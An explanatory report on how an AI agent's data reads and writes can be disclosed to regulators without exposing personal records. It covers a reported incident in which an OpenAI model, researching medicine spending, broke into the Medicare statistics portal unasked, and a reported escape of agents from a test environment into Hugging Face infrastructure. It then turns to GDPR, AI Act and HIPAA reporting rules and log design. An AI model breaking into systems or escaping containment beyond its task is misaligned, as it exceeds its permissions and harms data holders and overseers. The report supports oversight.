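# Disclosing an AI agent's data reads and writes to regulators without exposing personal records

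## The problem, shown in a real incident

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that acts through tools such as database queries, file operations, web requests and email. When an agent causes an incident, for instance by entering a computer system without permission or changing records it had no instruction to touch, a regulator needs to know which data it read and which it changed. That list, with times and tools, is the agent's access record. Somebody has to compile it from logs, which often contain a lot of personal information about people who had no part in the incident. Giving the regulator the record without exposing those people involves both law and technique. The techniques range from blacking out names to cryptographic proofs about data that stays hidden.

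### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 10 September 2026, Australian time, OpenAI's security team emailed Services Australia, the government agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, about the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Researchers use this public web portal to look up total health spending and drug subsidies. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) prints the main passages of the email. The security team wrote that one of OpenAI's models had found a way to run instructions on the portal's server without a private account or password. The model had read "portions of internal program files and settings", obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. The team reported that OpenAI's review had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials",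 and none that it had deleted data or established ongoing access. OpenAI offered the agency a briefing and supporting evidence.

The access had happened twelve weeks earlier, between about four and five in the morning of Friday 19 June. It was still 18 June in the United States, and most press reports give that date. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, which fits neither the emails nor OpenAI's own account and looks like a slip. OpenAI's security team had the incident on file by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the company knew for at least 29 days before it emailed the agency. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the delay from first access. The email then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for tip-offs from the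 public.

The model broke in without being asked to. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was supposed to use published statistics to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It had difficulty finding those statistics, tried without success to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and then turned to the Medicare portal.

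### Reads, writes and the parties

An agent like this one works in a loop. The model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the action to take, such as fetching a page, running a query or saving a file. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next call. That software can also log each call, recording the time, the tool, the request and sometimes the full result.

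A read is an action that brings data to the agent, and a write is one that creates, alters or deletes data. The test file on the Medicare server involved one write followed by one read. Retrieving the list of files was also a read, though by OpenAI's description it returned only the list, not the files' contents. Data counts as read whether or not the agent uses it, so a search that returns fifty rows is a read of all fifty even if the agent needs only one.

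An incident of this kind involves four parties. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and usually holds its log, here OpenAI. Laws often split this role between a provider, who develops the system, and a deployer, who uses it. The data holder is the organisation whose database or site the agent touched, here Services Australia. The regulator is any public authority that has to establish what happened. In the Medicare case, several bodies shared that work, including a taskforce led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and, for forensics, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. An affected person is someone whose personal data the agent read or changed.

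The operator and the data holder each know things the other does not. OpenAI's review also identified activity at the Victorian Department of Health, where agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, OpenAI said it was unclear whether the agents should have had access to that information, and that this depended on the Victorian agency's access policies. An operator's log can show that an agent read a file, but often not whether the agent was allowed to.

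### What was touched, whose it was, and whether to believe the answer

A regulator reading OpenAI's email had to find out what data the agent had read or written, whose data it was, and whether the answers could be trusted.

The email was reasonably informative, for its length, about what the agent had touched. It distinguished reads from writes and gave the kind of file in each case. But it was not an access record, because the passages quoted above describe "portions" of files without saying which files. An engineer at Services Australia could not have found the same files on the server from that wording alone.

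It was unusually easy to establish whose data was involved because the portal held only aggregate figures, meaning totals over many people. Cyprus Mail reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said it contained no individual medical claims, benefit payments, banking details or patient histories. If that is right, the agent could have read every statistic on the portal without reading about any one patient, and nobody had to search the log for names.

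Most databases that agents work with are not like that, so somebody has to match records to people. An ordinary data breach at an Australian clinic shows what this can involve. In September 2023, Top Health Doctors suffered a breach that, by its first analysis, affected about 5,500 customers. It gave those customers' details to Services Australia so that the agency could find out which of its own customers' Medicare or welfare numbers had been exposed. Services Australia's *Notice of a Data Matching Program* (2023) announced the exercise, and its *Notice of a Data Matching Program* (2026) announced another for a June 2026 breach at Partnered Health. There may have been no better way to protect the patients, but the data had to go to one more organisation before anyone could tell whose it was.

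The Medicare case is most instructive about trust, because OpenAI's account changed. On 28 September, eighteen days after the email, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology that again set out what it knew. According to the passages in IT-Online, the model had "retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files". Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) also lists credentials (passwords, keys and the like) as accessed, along with source code. In the email, OpenAI had said it had no evidence that credentials were accessed, and had mentioned one small test file rather than "files". Services Australia had already said that the agent wrote files to an internal server, a claim that was still under investigation when Tom's Hardware reported it.

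Perhaps the email honestly summarized what OpenAI had found by then, and the review got further in those eighteen days. Even so, an official who relied on the email had one less reason to replace the portal's passwords and keys, and a stolen credential may open other systems. How reliable a finding of "no evidence" is depends on what the logs recorded.

The government had little evidence of its own against which to check OpenAI's account. Its security agencies had not detected the intrusion, and Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September, KBIA reported. One part of the email could be checked independently, and by 15 September the agency's security staff had confirmed that the vulnerability existed. This showed that the agent could have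 got in as OpenAI described, but not that it had read only what OpenAI listed. To establish that, the agency needed either good logs of its own or some reason to rely on OpenAI's.

Ministers faced the same uncertainty. On 24 September, Marles said that the agents' dealings with three other Australian sites appeared to have been "entirely normal" and to have involved access only to public information, according to Information Age. Four days later, OpenAI described the exposed key in Victoria and the failed attempts to get past access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare.

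Even so, it seems right for an operator to report an incident before it has all the facts, whatever its legal reporting duties. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had learnt "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. A regulator should therefore expect first reports to be wrong in places, and will want a way to check them that does not depend on the operator's good faith.

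### Why the log is itself sensitive

If OpenAI had attached its full log to the email, Services Australia could have looked for the credentials itself. But a log that keeps results in full would also have put those credentials, and the method of entry, in a shared inbox.

Personal data makes the difficulty worse. It is information about a person who can be identified by name, by a number, or by a combination of details such as birth date and postcode. The prompt, the text that gives the agent its task, may name a patient and describe a complaint, and this ends up in the agent's log. Query results may also be logged whole, including rows the agent didn't need. For a write, a thorough log keeps the old value next to the new one so that people can see what the agent changed and reverse it, and the log may then be the only place where the old value still exists.

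Removing these contents can still leave an entry that exposes a patient. Suppose the entry keeps only a patient number, a time, and the name of the table the agent queried. If that table holds appointments at an addiction service or a cancer clinic, anyone who can connect the number to a person learns something about that person's health. The log can also combine information that the original systems kept separate. A receptionist at one clinic may be unable to see another clinic's appointments, but an agent that works across all the clinics leaves its entries in one file.

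### The clinic example

The following case and all its numbers are invented. It illustrates the harder part of the problem, which the Medicare portal cannot because it held no patient records.

A clinic group with 200,000 patients runs a booking agent that moves appointments when a doctor is away. One night a fault causes it to change bookings it wasn't told to change.

| In the invented example | Number |
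|---|---|
| Patients of the clinic group | 200,000 |
| Actions in the agent's log for the night | 1,200 |
| Records read | 480, belonging to 412 people |
| Records changed | 37, belonging to 35 people |
| People with a changed record at the sexual health clinic | 3 of the 35 |

One of the 1,200 entries might look like this:

```
02:14:07   update_booking   clinic: sexual health
patient:   Helen Price, born 1991
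old value: 12 May, 09:20, follow-up on test result
new value: cancelled
```

The table counts actions, records and people separately. An action is one tool call. Many calls touch no patient record, such as those that check a doctor's calendar or that fail and have to run again, while a single search can read dozens of records. The 480 records belong to 412 people because some people have more than one. The 35 people whose records were changed are all among the 412, since this agent reads a booking before it changes it. The agent read the other 377 people's records without changing them, and most of those people will not know that it did.

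The clinic group both runs the agent and holds the data, unlike OpenAI, which had broken into somebody else's system. This makes some things easier, because the group knows what its tables mean and who its patients are. It also means that there may be no outside organisation with a second set of logs to compare with the group's own.

### How disclosure goes wrong

The group could send the regulator the entire log. The regulator could then examine every action from that night, but it would also hold health information about 412 people, most of whose care did not change. The group also can't be sure that the log would stay with the regulator. ABC News obtained OpenAI's email to Services Australia, and a minister later tabled almost 100 pages of related emails and text messages in parliament. The passages that became public named no patients, but a copy of the clinic log would name hundreds.

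Or the group could report in one sentence that its agent changed 37 records and that it has no evidence of other harm. This exposes nobody, but the regulator can't tell from it whether 37 is correct, whether the lost appointments were urgent, or whether the group has contacted the patients. Even accurate totals can leave it unclear how many people were affected. If the group reports that the agent read 412 people's records and changed 35 people's, without stating the overlap, the number could be anything from 412 to 447.

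Both versions depend on a sound log. An employee could delete embarrassing entries before anyone outside sees them, which would destroy the log's integrity, the property that recorded entries are unaltered. Actions that were never logged are probably a bigger worry. If the agent's email tool never wrote to the log, any emails the agent sent to patients that night would be missing from both the full log and the one-sentence summary, even though nobody lied. The log would lack completeness, the property that every relevant action was recorded. A regulator could verify that all 1,200 entries are unaltered and still not know about the emails.

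A recipient could also learn more than the group meant to disclose. Suppose the group replaces each name with a code and sends only the 37 changes, with the clinic and time of each appointment. A reader of the list knows that an acquaintance lost a 9.20 doctor's appointment on 12 May, but not what it was for. If only one line has that date and time, the reader now knows that the acquaintance is a patient of the sexual health clinic, and can recognise the same code anywhere else it appears. The group could prevent this by leaving out the clinic and the time, but a regulator would want both to judge how serious the cancellations were.

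## What the law requires to be reported and what regulators may demand

Under most reporting laws, the clinic group would disclose information in stages. It would first send a short notice within hours or days, with almost no personal detail, and then follow-up reports as it learned more. Sometimes the regulator also investigates and can demand the underlying records, up to the entire log.

### First notice of a data breach

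In the EU, the main reporting duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies whether or not an AI system was involved. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For the bookings, the controller is the clinic group. When an outside agent breaks into a database, the controller is normally the organisation that holds the data, so it has to notify the regulator even though the agent's operator may know more about the breach.

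A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. An agent's reads and writes can therefore both result in a breach. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2023), which brings together the national data protection authorities, distinguish breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. An agent that opens a file it has no right to see breaches confidentiality. One that wrongly cancels a booking breaches integrity, and possibly availability if staff can't recover the original.

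Article 33 of the GDPR requires a controller to notify the supervisory authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A later notice must give reasons for the delay. The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach, which the EDPB takes to mean being reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A controller with weak monitoring may therefore lawfully notify months after the agent's first action.

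An Article 33 notice must describe the breach, including, "where possible", the categories and approximate numbers of people and records concerned. It must also give a contact point, the likely consequences, and the measures the controller has taken or proposes to take. The notice need not include names, copies of records or log extracts.

A Spanish case suggests how little the public may learn at this stage. On 14 September 2026 Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, publicised the first notification it had received of a breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent. According to The Straits Times' *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report*, a third party used an agent built on a widely known language model, and the agent logged in to an organisation's system, searched for and found a weakness, altered personal data and viewed billing records. The AEPD named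 neither the organisation nor the model, and the article does not give the number of people or records affected. The notification may well include approximate numbers, since Article 33 calls for them. But even a complete notice need not identify the people whose data the agent changed or state whether the old values survive.

The organisation that notified the AEPD was the victim. The agent's operator was presumably the attacker, who is unlikely to volunteer a log, so the AEPD may have to reconstruct the agent's actions from that organisation's records alone.

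The clinic group is in a better position, because it has the agent's log. Suppose that it is in an EU country and that staff discover the fault at 8.30 on a Tuesday morning. The group has until 8.30 on Friday to send something like this:

| What Article 33 asks for | The clinic group's first notice |
|---|---|
| Nature of the breach | Our booking agent changed appointments overnight without instruction. We have no sign so far that data left our systems. |
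| People concerned | Patients. About 35 had a booking changed. The agent read the records of about 410 people in all, including those 35. |
| Records concerned | Booking records, about 40 changed and 480 read. They contain names, birth years, appointment times and reasons for visits. |
| Contact | Data protection officer, with telephone number and email address |
| Likely consequences | Missed or late care. A few of the changed bookings are for sexual health. |
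| Measures | We have switched off the agent and preserved the log. Staff are restoring bookings and phoning patients. |
| To follow | The cause, and whether the agent sent emails that its log does not show |

The group can write all of this from counts, but it is harder to decide which reads to count. The agent had permission to read bookings in order to move appointments, so perhaps only the 35 people with changed bookings suffered a breach. If the fault also made it open bookings it had no reason to open, the number could be as high as 412. Article 33 doesn't specify how to count in such a case, and giving both numbers and their overlap seems better than picking one. If the risk to patients is high, Article 34 separately requires the group to tell them directly.

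### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR's rules on reporting breaches may change. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed in the Council of the EU on a negotiating position for the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), controllers would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach, and would have to report only breaches likely to result in a high risk. They would report through a national entry point, a single portal in each country for incidents under several EU laws. An earlier draft from June, in the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), also provided for a common template for breach notices.

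None of this is law yet. Talks can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported in late October that Parliament had no position and that the file had drawn more than 1,000 amendments. The Council's text gives no date for a vote in Parliament.

The higher threshold would probably matter more than the extra day. At present a controller must notify unless the breach is unlikely to create a risk. Under the Council's text it would not have to report a breach that carries an ordinary risk, and it would judge the risk itself from its own log. The clinic group would still have to notify because of the sexual health bookings, but a firm whose agent had read several hundred delivery addresses might not.

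The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed the higher threshold and the longer deadline. They think the changes would reduce paperwork without compromising data protection, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*. That may be right for ordinary breaches, but there is more reason to doubt it for breaches involving agents, because a controller whose log omits half of the reads will tend to underestimate the risk. If its estimate falls below the threshold, it won't report the breach and no regulator will check the estimate.

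### First notice of an AI incident

The EU's AI Act adds duties based on the AI system or model rather than the data. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises the market. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

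Both duties depend on the meaning of "serious incident". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definition, which covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not specifically list unauthorised reading or changing of data, but either can qualify through its consequences or as an infringement of fundamental rights, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the protection of personal data.

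The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 would narrow that last route. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system for authorities. But according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), infringements of rights would be reportable only if they were significant and large in scale. Thirty-five patients may be too few to meet that test. The Commission published the draft on 26 September 2025, and its *AI Act* (2025) announcement invited comments until 7 November. A final version may set a different threshold.

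The start dates for the high-risk rules have also moved, because a separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the changes are in force. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. De Smedt's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) gives the same dates, reported when negotiators reached their deal. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it can have little practical effect until these rules start. The booking agent may never come under it, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage but not ordinary scheduling.

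The duties for general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can comply, and in November 2025 the Commission published a matching report template. The code's deadlines largely follow those of Article 73:

| Outcome | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of practice, general-purpose models |
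|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the nine items of information the code calls for. Seven belong in the initial report: the start and end dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the provider's response, and the provider's recommendations to the authorities. The other two are a root cause analysis and any related patterns from the provider's monitoring, including near misses.

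None of the nine is an access record. A provider could mention reads and writes under the chain of events, but the code does not require it to list them. Under evidence, the provider describes the material it has, so it might state that it holds complete tool logs for the period without attaching any. That is a good starting point from the point of view of affected people, but it isn't enough for a data holder that needs to know which files the agent opened.

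### Which agent incidents count

Lawyers disagree about how many agent incidents the AI Act covers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable under the Act, but that future ones may not be.

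The distinction may depend on which model was involved. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the attackers as agents built on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one. Article 55 applies once a provider places a model on the EU market, so the duty can arise if a released model took part. It would be harder to apply the article to an unreleased model acting alone. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face attack mainly on a model it had never released.

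Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. One could argue that an agent on another company's server is in real-world conditions, whatever its developer intended. But the Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data, and an escape doesn't meet that definition. Treating an escape as real-world testing fits the law's purpose better but its wording less well, so a company could defend not reporting it.

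Even a released model can behave alarmingly without producing any of the four outcomes. According to The Next Web's article, an incident with no demonstrated harm has no obvious reporting deadline. This may apply to an agent that reads a thousand files and does nothing with them. For signatories, some of these incidents do have a deadline, because the code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks.

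Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning both companies by late November. Such voluntary briefings are useful, but the company decides what they include.

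### First notices in the United States

If the clinic group were American, its main duty would come from the rules under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, which bind health care providers, insurers and their contractors. The rules define a breach as unpermitted acquisition, access, use or disclosure of health information that compromises its security or privacy. They presume a compromise unless the organisation can show a low probability that one occurred. The definition does not mention alteration, so the 37 changed bookings fit it less easily than the GDPR's definition, and any unnecessary reads may be stronger grounds for a notice.

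The organisation must write to affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. The letter explains what happened and which types of information were involved. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the organisation notifies the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) at the same time. It can report smaller breaches to HHS up to 60 days after the end of the calendar year. With at most 412 people affected, the clinic group would fall below the 500-person threshold and might not report a breach in May to HHS until the following March.

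State laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, require even less detail about data. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare break-in, as OpenAI described it, would probably not have qualified.

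New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The law is otherwise close to California's, following amendments that the governor negotiated. Neither law would cover a clinic whose booking agent went wrong. Arnold and Llerena took the Hugging Face attack as evidence that the United States needs better rules for sharing information about such incidents, and the present definitions make that hard to dispute.

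### Follow-up reports

First notices are often wrong, and the laws allow for this. Under Article 33 a controller can supply information in phases, provided it does so without undue further delay. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that Article 73 of the AI Act likewise permits an incomplete initial report. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. For an agent, that might rule out retraining the model or rewriting its instructions straight away, though switching the agent off should be allowed.

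Signatories to the code for general-purpose models send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A similar timetable would have suited the Medicare case, where OpenAI's account of the credentials changed after its first email.

At this stage, the regulator mostly gets better numbers and an explanation. The clinic group would replace "about 40" with 37 and say whether the agent had sent emails. The root cause analysis can include personal data because the code requires it to describe the model's outputs and the inputs that contributed to them. An agent's inputs include whatever its tools returned, so an accurate account of why it cancelled Helen Price's appointment might quote her booking, although the report could almost always describe the booking without her name.

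Article 33 also requires the controller to document every breach, including its effects and the remedial action, in enough detail for the authority to verify compliance. This duty applies whatever the level of risk, so there should be a written record of even a breach too minor to notify, which an inspector can ask for later.

### Investigations and access to logs

Once a regulator opens an investigation, it can demand more than approximate numbers. Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities order a controller to provide any information they need for their tasks. They can also obtain access to all personal data necessary for those tasks, and to premises and equipment. A clinic can't refuse because the log is about patients. However, Article 90 lets member states adjust the powers over data and premises where the controller owes professional secrecy, as doctors do, so the exact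 rules vary by country.

The AI Act deals with logs directly, but only for high-risk systems, and from the same 2027 and 2028 dates. Four of its articles fit together:

- **Article 12:** the system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime.
- **Article 19:** the provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Article 26:** the deployer does the same with the logs under its control.
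- **Article 21:** an authority that makes a reasoned request gets access to the logs under the provider's control.

Article 12 requires the log to cover events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, but the Act prescribes specific entries only for certain biometric systems. A provider could probably comply with a log that records when the agent queried a database but not which rows came back. The provider must hand over only logs "under its control", so a request to it may produce nothing if the log sits on the deployer's servers. None of the four articles requires an outside data holder to keep its own log.

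A six-month minimum is also short for incidents that nobody notices. The log of the June break-in at the Medicare portal could have been deleted by 19 December, about ten weeks after OpenAI's executives appeared before the Australian parliament. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can lengthen or shorten the period. Signatories to the code for general-purpose models keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but that helps only if they saved the relevant log entries before those were deleted. Financial Express reports that since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents from providers of these models and interview their employees.

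The minimum-necessary rule in HIPAA, the American health privacy law, normally allows an organisation to disclose only the health information that the purpose requires. The rule does not apply when HHS investigates compliance with HIPAA. Other health oversight agencies, such as state licensing boards, can also receive patient data without patients' consent for audits and investigations that the law authorises. The rule applies to these disclosures, but the organisation may rely on an official's statement that the request is for the minimum necessary, if that reliance is reasonable.

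HIPAA requires an organisation to tell patients, on request, about most disclosures of their data made in the previous six years for purposes other than treatment, payment or its own operations. Each entry must give the date, the recipient, a description of the data and the purpose. Disclosures to oversight agencies are included, although an agency can have an entry temporarily withheld if revealing it would impede an investigation. Sending the full clinic log would create an entry for each of 412 people, while sending only totals, or data that meets HIPAA's de-identification standard, would create none.

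### Confidentiality once the regulator has the data

Article 54 of the GDPR binds the members and staff of data protection authorities to professional secrecy, during and after their term of office. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep what they obtain confidential. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess the risk and exercise their powers, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The article mainly lists commercial and governmental interests, such as trade secrets, source code and national security. Patients rely instead on data protection law, which Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves in force.

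In the United States, HHS may disclose patient information from a HIPAA investigation only to establish or enforce compliance or where other law requires it. SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from the California Public Records Act, but the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. New York's freedom of information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information whose release would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. An exemption from public-records law does not bind a parliament or a court, and the Medicare emails became public partly because a minister tabled them.

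### Data minimisation against the complete log

The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. It applies to the regulator as well as to the clinic group. But the GDPR also gives the regulator access to all the personal data its tasks require, so someone has to decide how much data that is.

The case for demanding the complete log is that an organisation that chooses the extracts also controls what the regulator can find. The clinic group might send its 37 changes in good faith but leave out a search that shows the fault began a week earlier. Investigators often don't know which entries matter until they have seen the ordinary ones around them. In Australia, officials who relied on OpenAI's first summary were wrong about credentials for more than two weeks. On this view, the whole log is necessary, so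 data minimisation doesn't prevent a regulator from demanding it.

However, most of the 412 patients have nothing to do with the fault, and giving the regulator the log creates another copy that can leak or end up in a court file. Some people will avoid a sexual health clinic if they think a software error could send records of their visits to a government office. Even the complete log would not reveal emails that the agent's email tool never recorded.

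The legal texts favour a middle course, at least where the operator cooperates. Because preserving a log is separate from disclosing it, a regulator can order the group to keep all 1,200 entries unaltered while asking first for counts, then for entries without names, and for identities only where a particular change needs explaining. This is close to what "strictly necessary" in Article 78 would mean in practice. This approach works less well when the regulator suspects the operator of hiding something, because the regulator then can't safely let the operator decide which entries are irrelevant.

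## Recording what an agent read and what it changed

A regulator can only ask for log entries that software has written. When the clinic group's agent cancelled Helen Price's appointment, the request passed through several systems. Each could keep its own log, but no single log would contain everything the regulator wants to know.

### One cancellation, four logs

Shortly before 02:14, the harness, which is the software that runs the agent, sends the language model a prompt to move the appointments on 12 May because a doctor is away that day. The model responds with a tool call requesting the day's bookings, and the harness passes the call to the booking tool. The tool presents a permission it obtained earlier from an authorisation server and queries the database. The database returns the matching rows, and the tool passes some or all of them to the harness, which adds them to the model's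 context, the text the model works from. The model then produces a second call, `update_booking`, which takes the same route, and the database changes the row.

| Log | What it can show about the cancellation | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own log, written by the harness | The prompt, the model's written reasoning, each call and its result | Anything that bypassed the harness |
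| Tool or gateway log | The request as it arrived and the reply as it left | Why the agent made the request |
| Authorisation server's log | Which account received a permission, for what and until when, and whether a person approved it | Whether the agent used the permission |
| Database audit log | The account, the time, the query and, for writes, often the old and new values | The prompt, and who was behind a shared account |

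A gateway is a component that every call to a service has to pass through, such as a mail server that handles all outgoing email.

If the booking tool uses one database account for both the receptionists and the agent, the database's log will record the change at 02:14 but not whether the agent made it. The group can avoid this by giving the agent its own account and giving each action an identifier that appears in all four logs. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe deploying agents without such an identifier to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The tool calls were all logged, but nobody could trace them to the applications they belonged to. Internal auditors, rather than an attack, exposed the problem.

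### What counts as a read

Incident reports often give the number of records an agent "accessed" without explaining where along this route the records were counted. The figures below extend the invented clinic example. The earlier counts of 480 records and 412 people refer to data that reached the model's context.

| Grade | Records | People |
|---|---|---|
| Read: scanned by the database | 31,000 | 24,000 |
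| Read: returned to the booking tool | 1,310 | 1,046 |
| Read: placed in the model's context | 480 | 412 |
| Read: passed on to someone else | None in the log | Unknown |
| Write: attempted | 44 | 42 |
| Write: committed | 37 | 35 |
| Write: reversed by Friday morning | 31 | 29 |
| Write: still in force on Friday morning | 6 | 6 |

A database without a suitable index has to scan every booking to find those on 12 May. The scanned rows stay inside the database, so it would be misleading to tell 24,000 people that an agent had read their records. But scanned rows can't always be ignored. If the agent asks how many bookings Helen Price has at the sexual health clinic, the database returns only the number 1, which reveals that she is a patient there.

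The booking tool received 1,310 rows and passed 480 to the model, perhaps because it shows the model only the first twenty results of each search. The other 830 reached the tool's memory and possibly its log, but not the model. They count as read only if one regards the tool as part of the agent. I.T. staff may say it isn't, but a patient whose details are now in the tool's log may disagree. It is safest to report both the 1,310 rows received and the 480 passed on.

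An agent passes data on when it puts the data in an email, a web request, a file or a message to another agent. This grade generally matters most to affected people and is the hardest to count. An agent can write "the patient at 9.20 is waiting for a test result" without copying any field exactly, so a search of outgoing messages for names and numbers would miss it. And if the model runs on a supplier's servers, everything in its context has already gone to another company.

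When an agent accesses another organisation's system, the data holder and the agent's operator could report different numbers and both be right, because they can't count the same things. A database's log can show what the database returned, but not what the agent's software did with it. The operator can see what entered the model's context, but may not know how many rows the database scanned or a remote tool discarded.

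### What counts as a change

The access record should include failed writes as well as successful ones. The booking agent tried to change 44 records. The database committed 37 of the changes, making them permanent, and rejected the other seven, for instance because a receptionist had the booking open. The rejected attempts harmed nobody, but they may show that the fault started earlier or reached further than the committed changes suggest.

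The log needs separate entries for a change and its reversal, because a change can affect patients before staff reverse it. By Friday morning staff had restored 31 of the 37 bookings, early enough that some of those patients were unaffected. Others may have already received a cancellation message or found that another patient had taken the slot. Anyone comparing Monday's table with Friday's would find only six differences and miss the 31 changes that staff had reversed.

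Staff need a booking's old value to restore it, and that value is personal data. Some logs instead store a hash, a short value that is computed from the data and changes if the data changes. Staff can use the hash of the old value to check that a booking recovered from a backup is the original, but they can't compute the booking directly from the hash. A plain hash also hides little when there are few possible values. A doctor who sees patients every ten minutes, eight hours a day, has fewer than 18,000 possible slots in a year. A computer could hash all of them in well under a second and find the one that matches.

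### What a usable entry holds

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) separates what an operator should put in an incident report from what it should keep in case investigators ask. The report would contain a redacted activity log or its non-sensitive parts, the exact model and system version, and a description of each tool that covers its version, the actions it allows and the data it gives access to. The operator would keep much more, including complete inputs and outputs for the model and the software around it, the model's written reasoning, every call the agent made or tried to make, what each tool returned, how the agent gained access, and the state of the tool before, during and after.

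Hospitals already have a standard for access logs, organised around the record rather than the agent. HL7, which sets standards for health data, publishes a format called FHIR for exchanging medical records. FHIR includes a type of log entry called AuditEvent, in which "agent" means anyone or anything that took part in the event, so one entry can list a receptionist, a program and a server as agents.

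| Information | Ezell and colleagues | FHIR AuditEvent | Personal content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Timestamps | Time of recording, and optionally of the event | Little alone, but identifying in combination |
| Who or what acted | Model and component identifiers, anonymised user and session identifiers | Participants and their roles | Avoidable if software and session identifiers suffice |
| Kind of action | Each call made or attempted | A code for create, read, update, delete or execute | None |
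| Authority | How the agent gained access | Purpose of use and applicable policy | Usually none |
| Outcome | Errors and their causes | Outcome code and description | None in a code, possible in free text |
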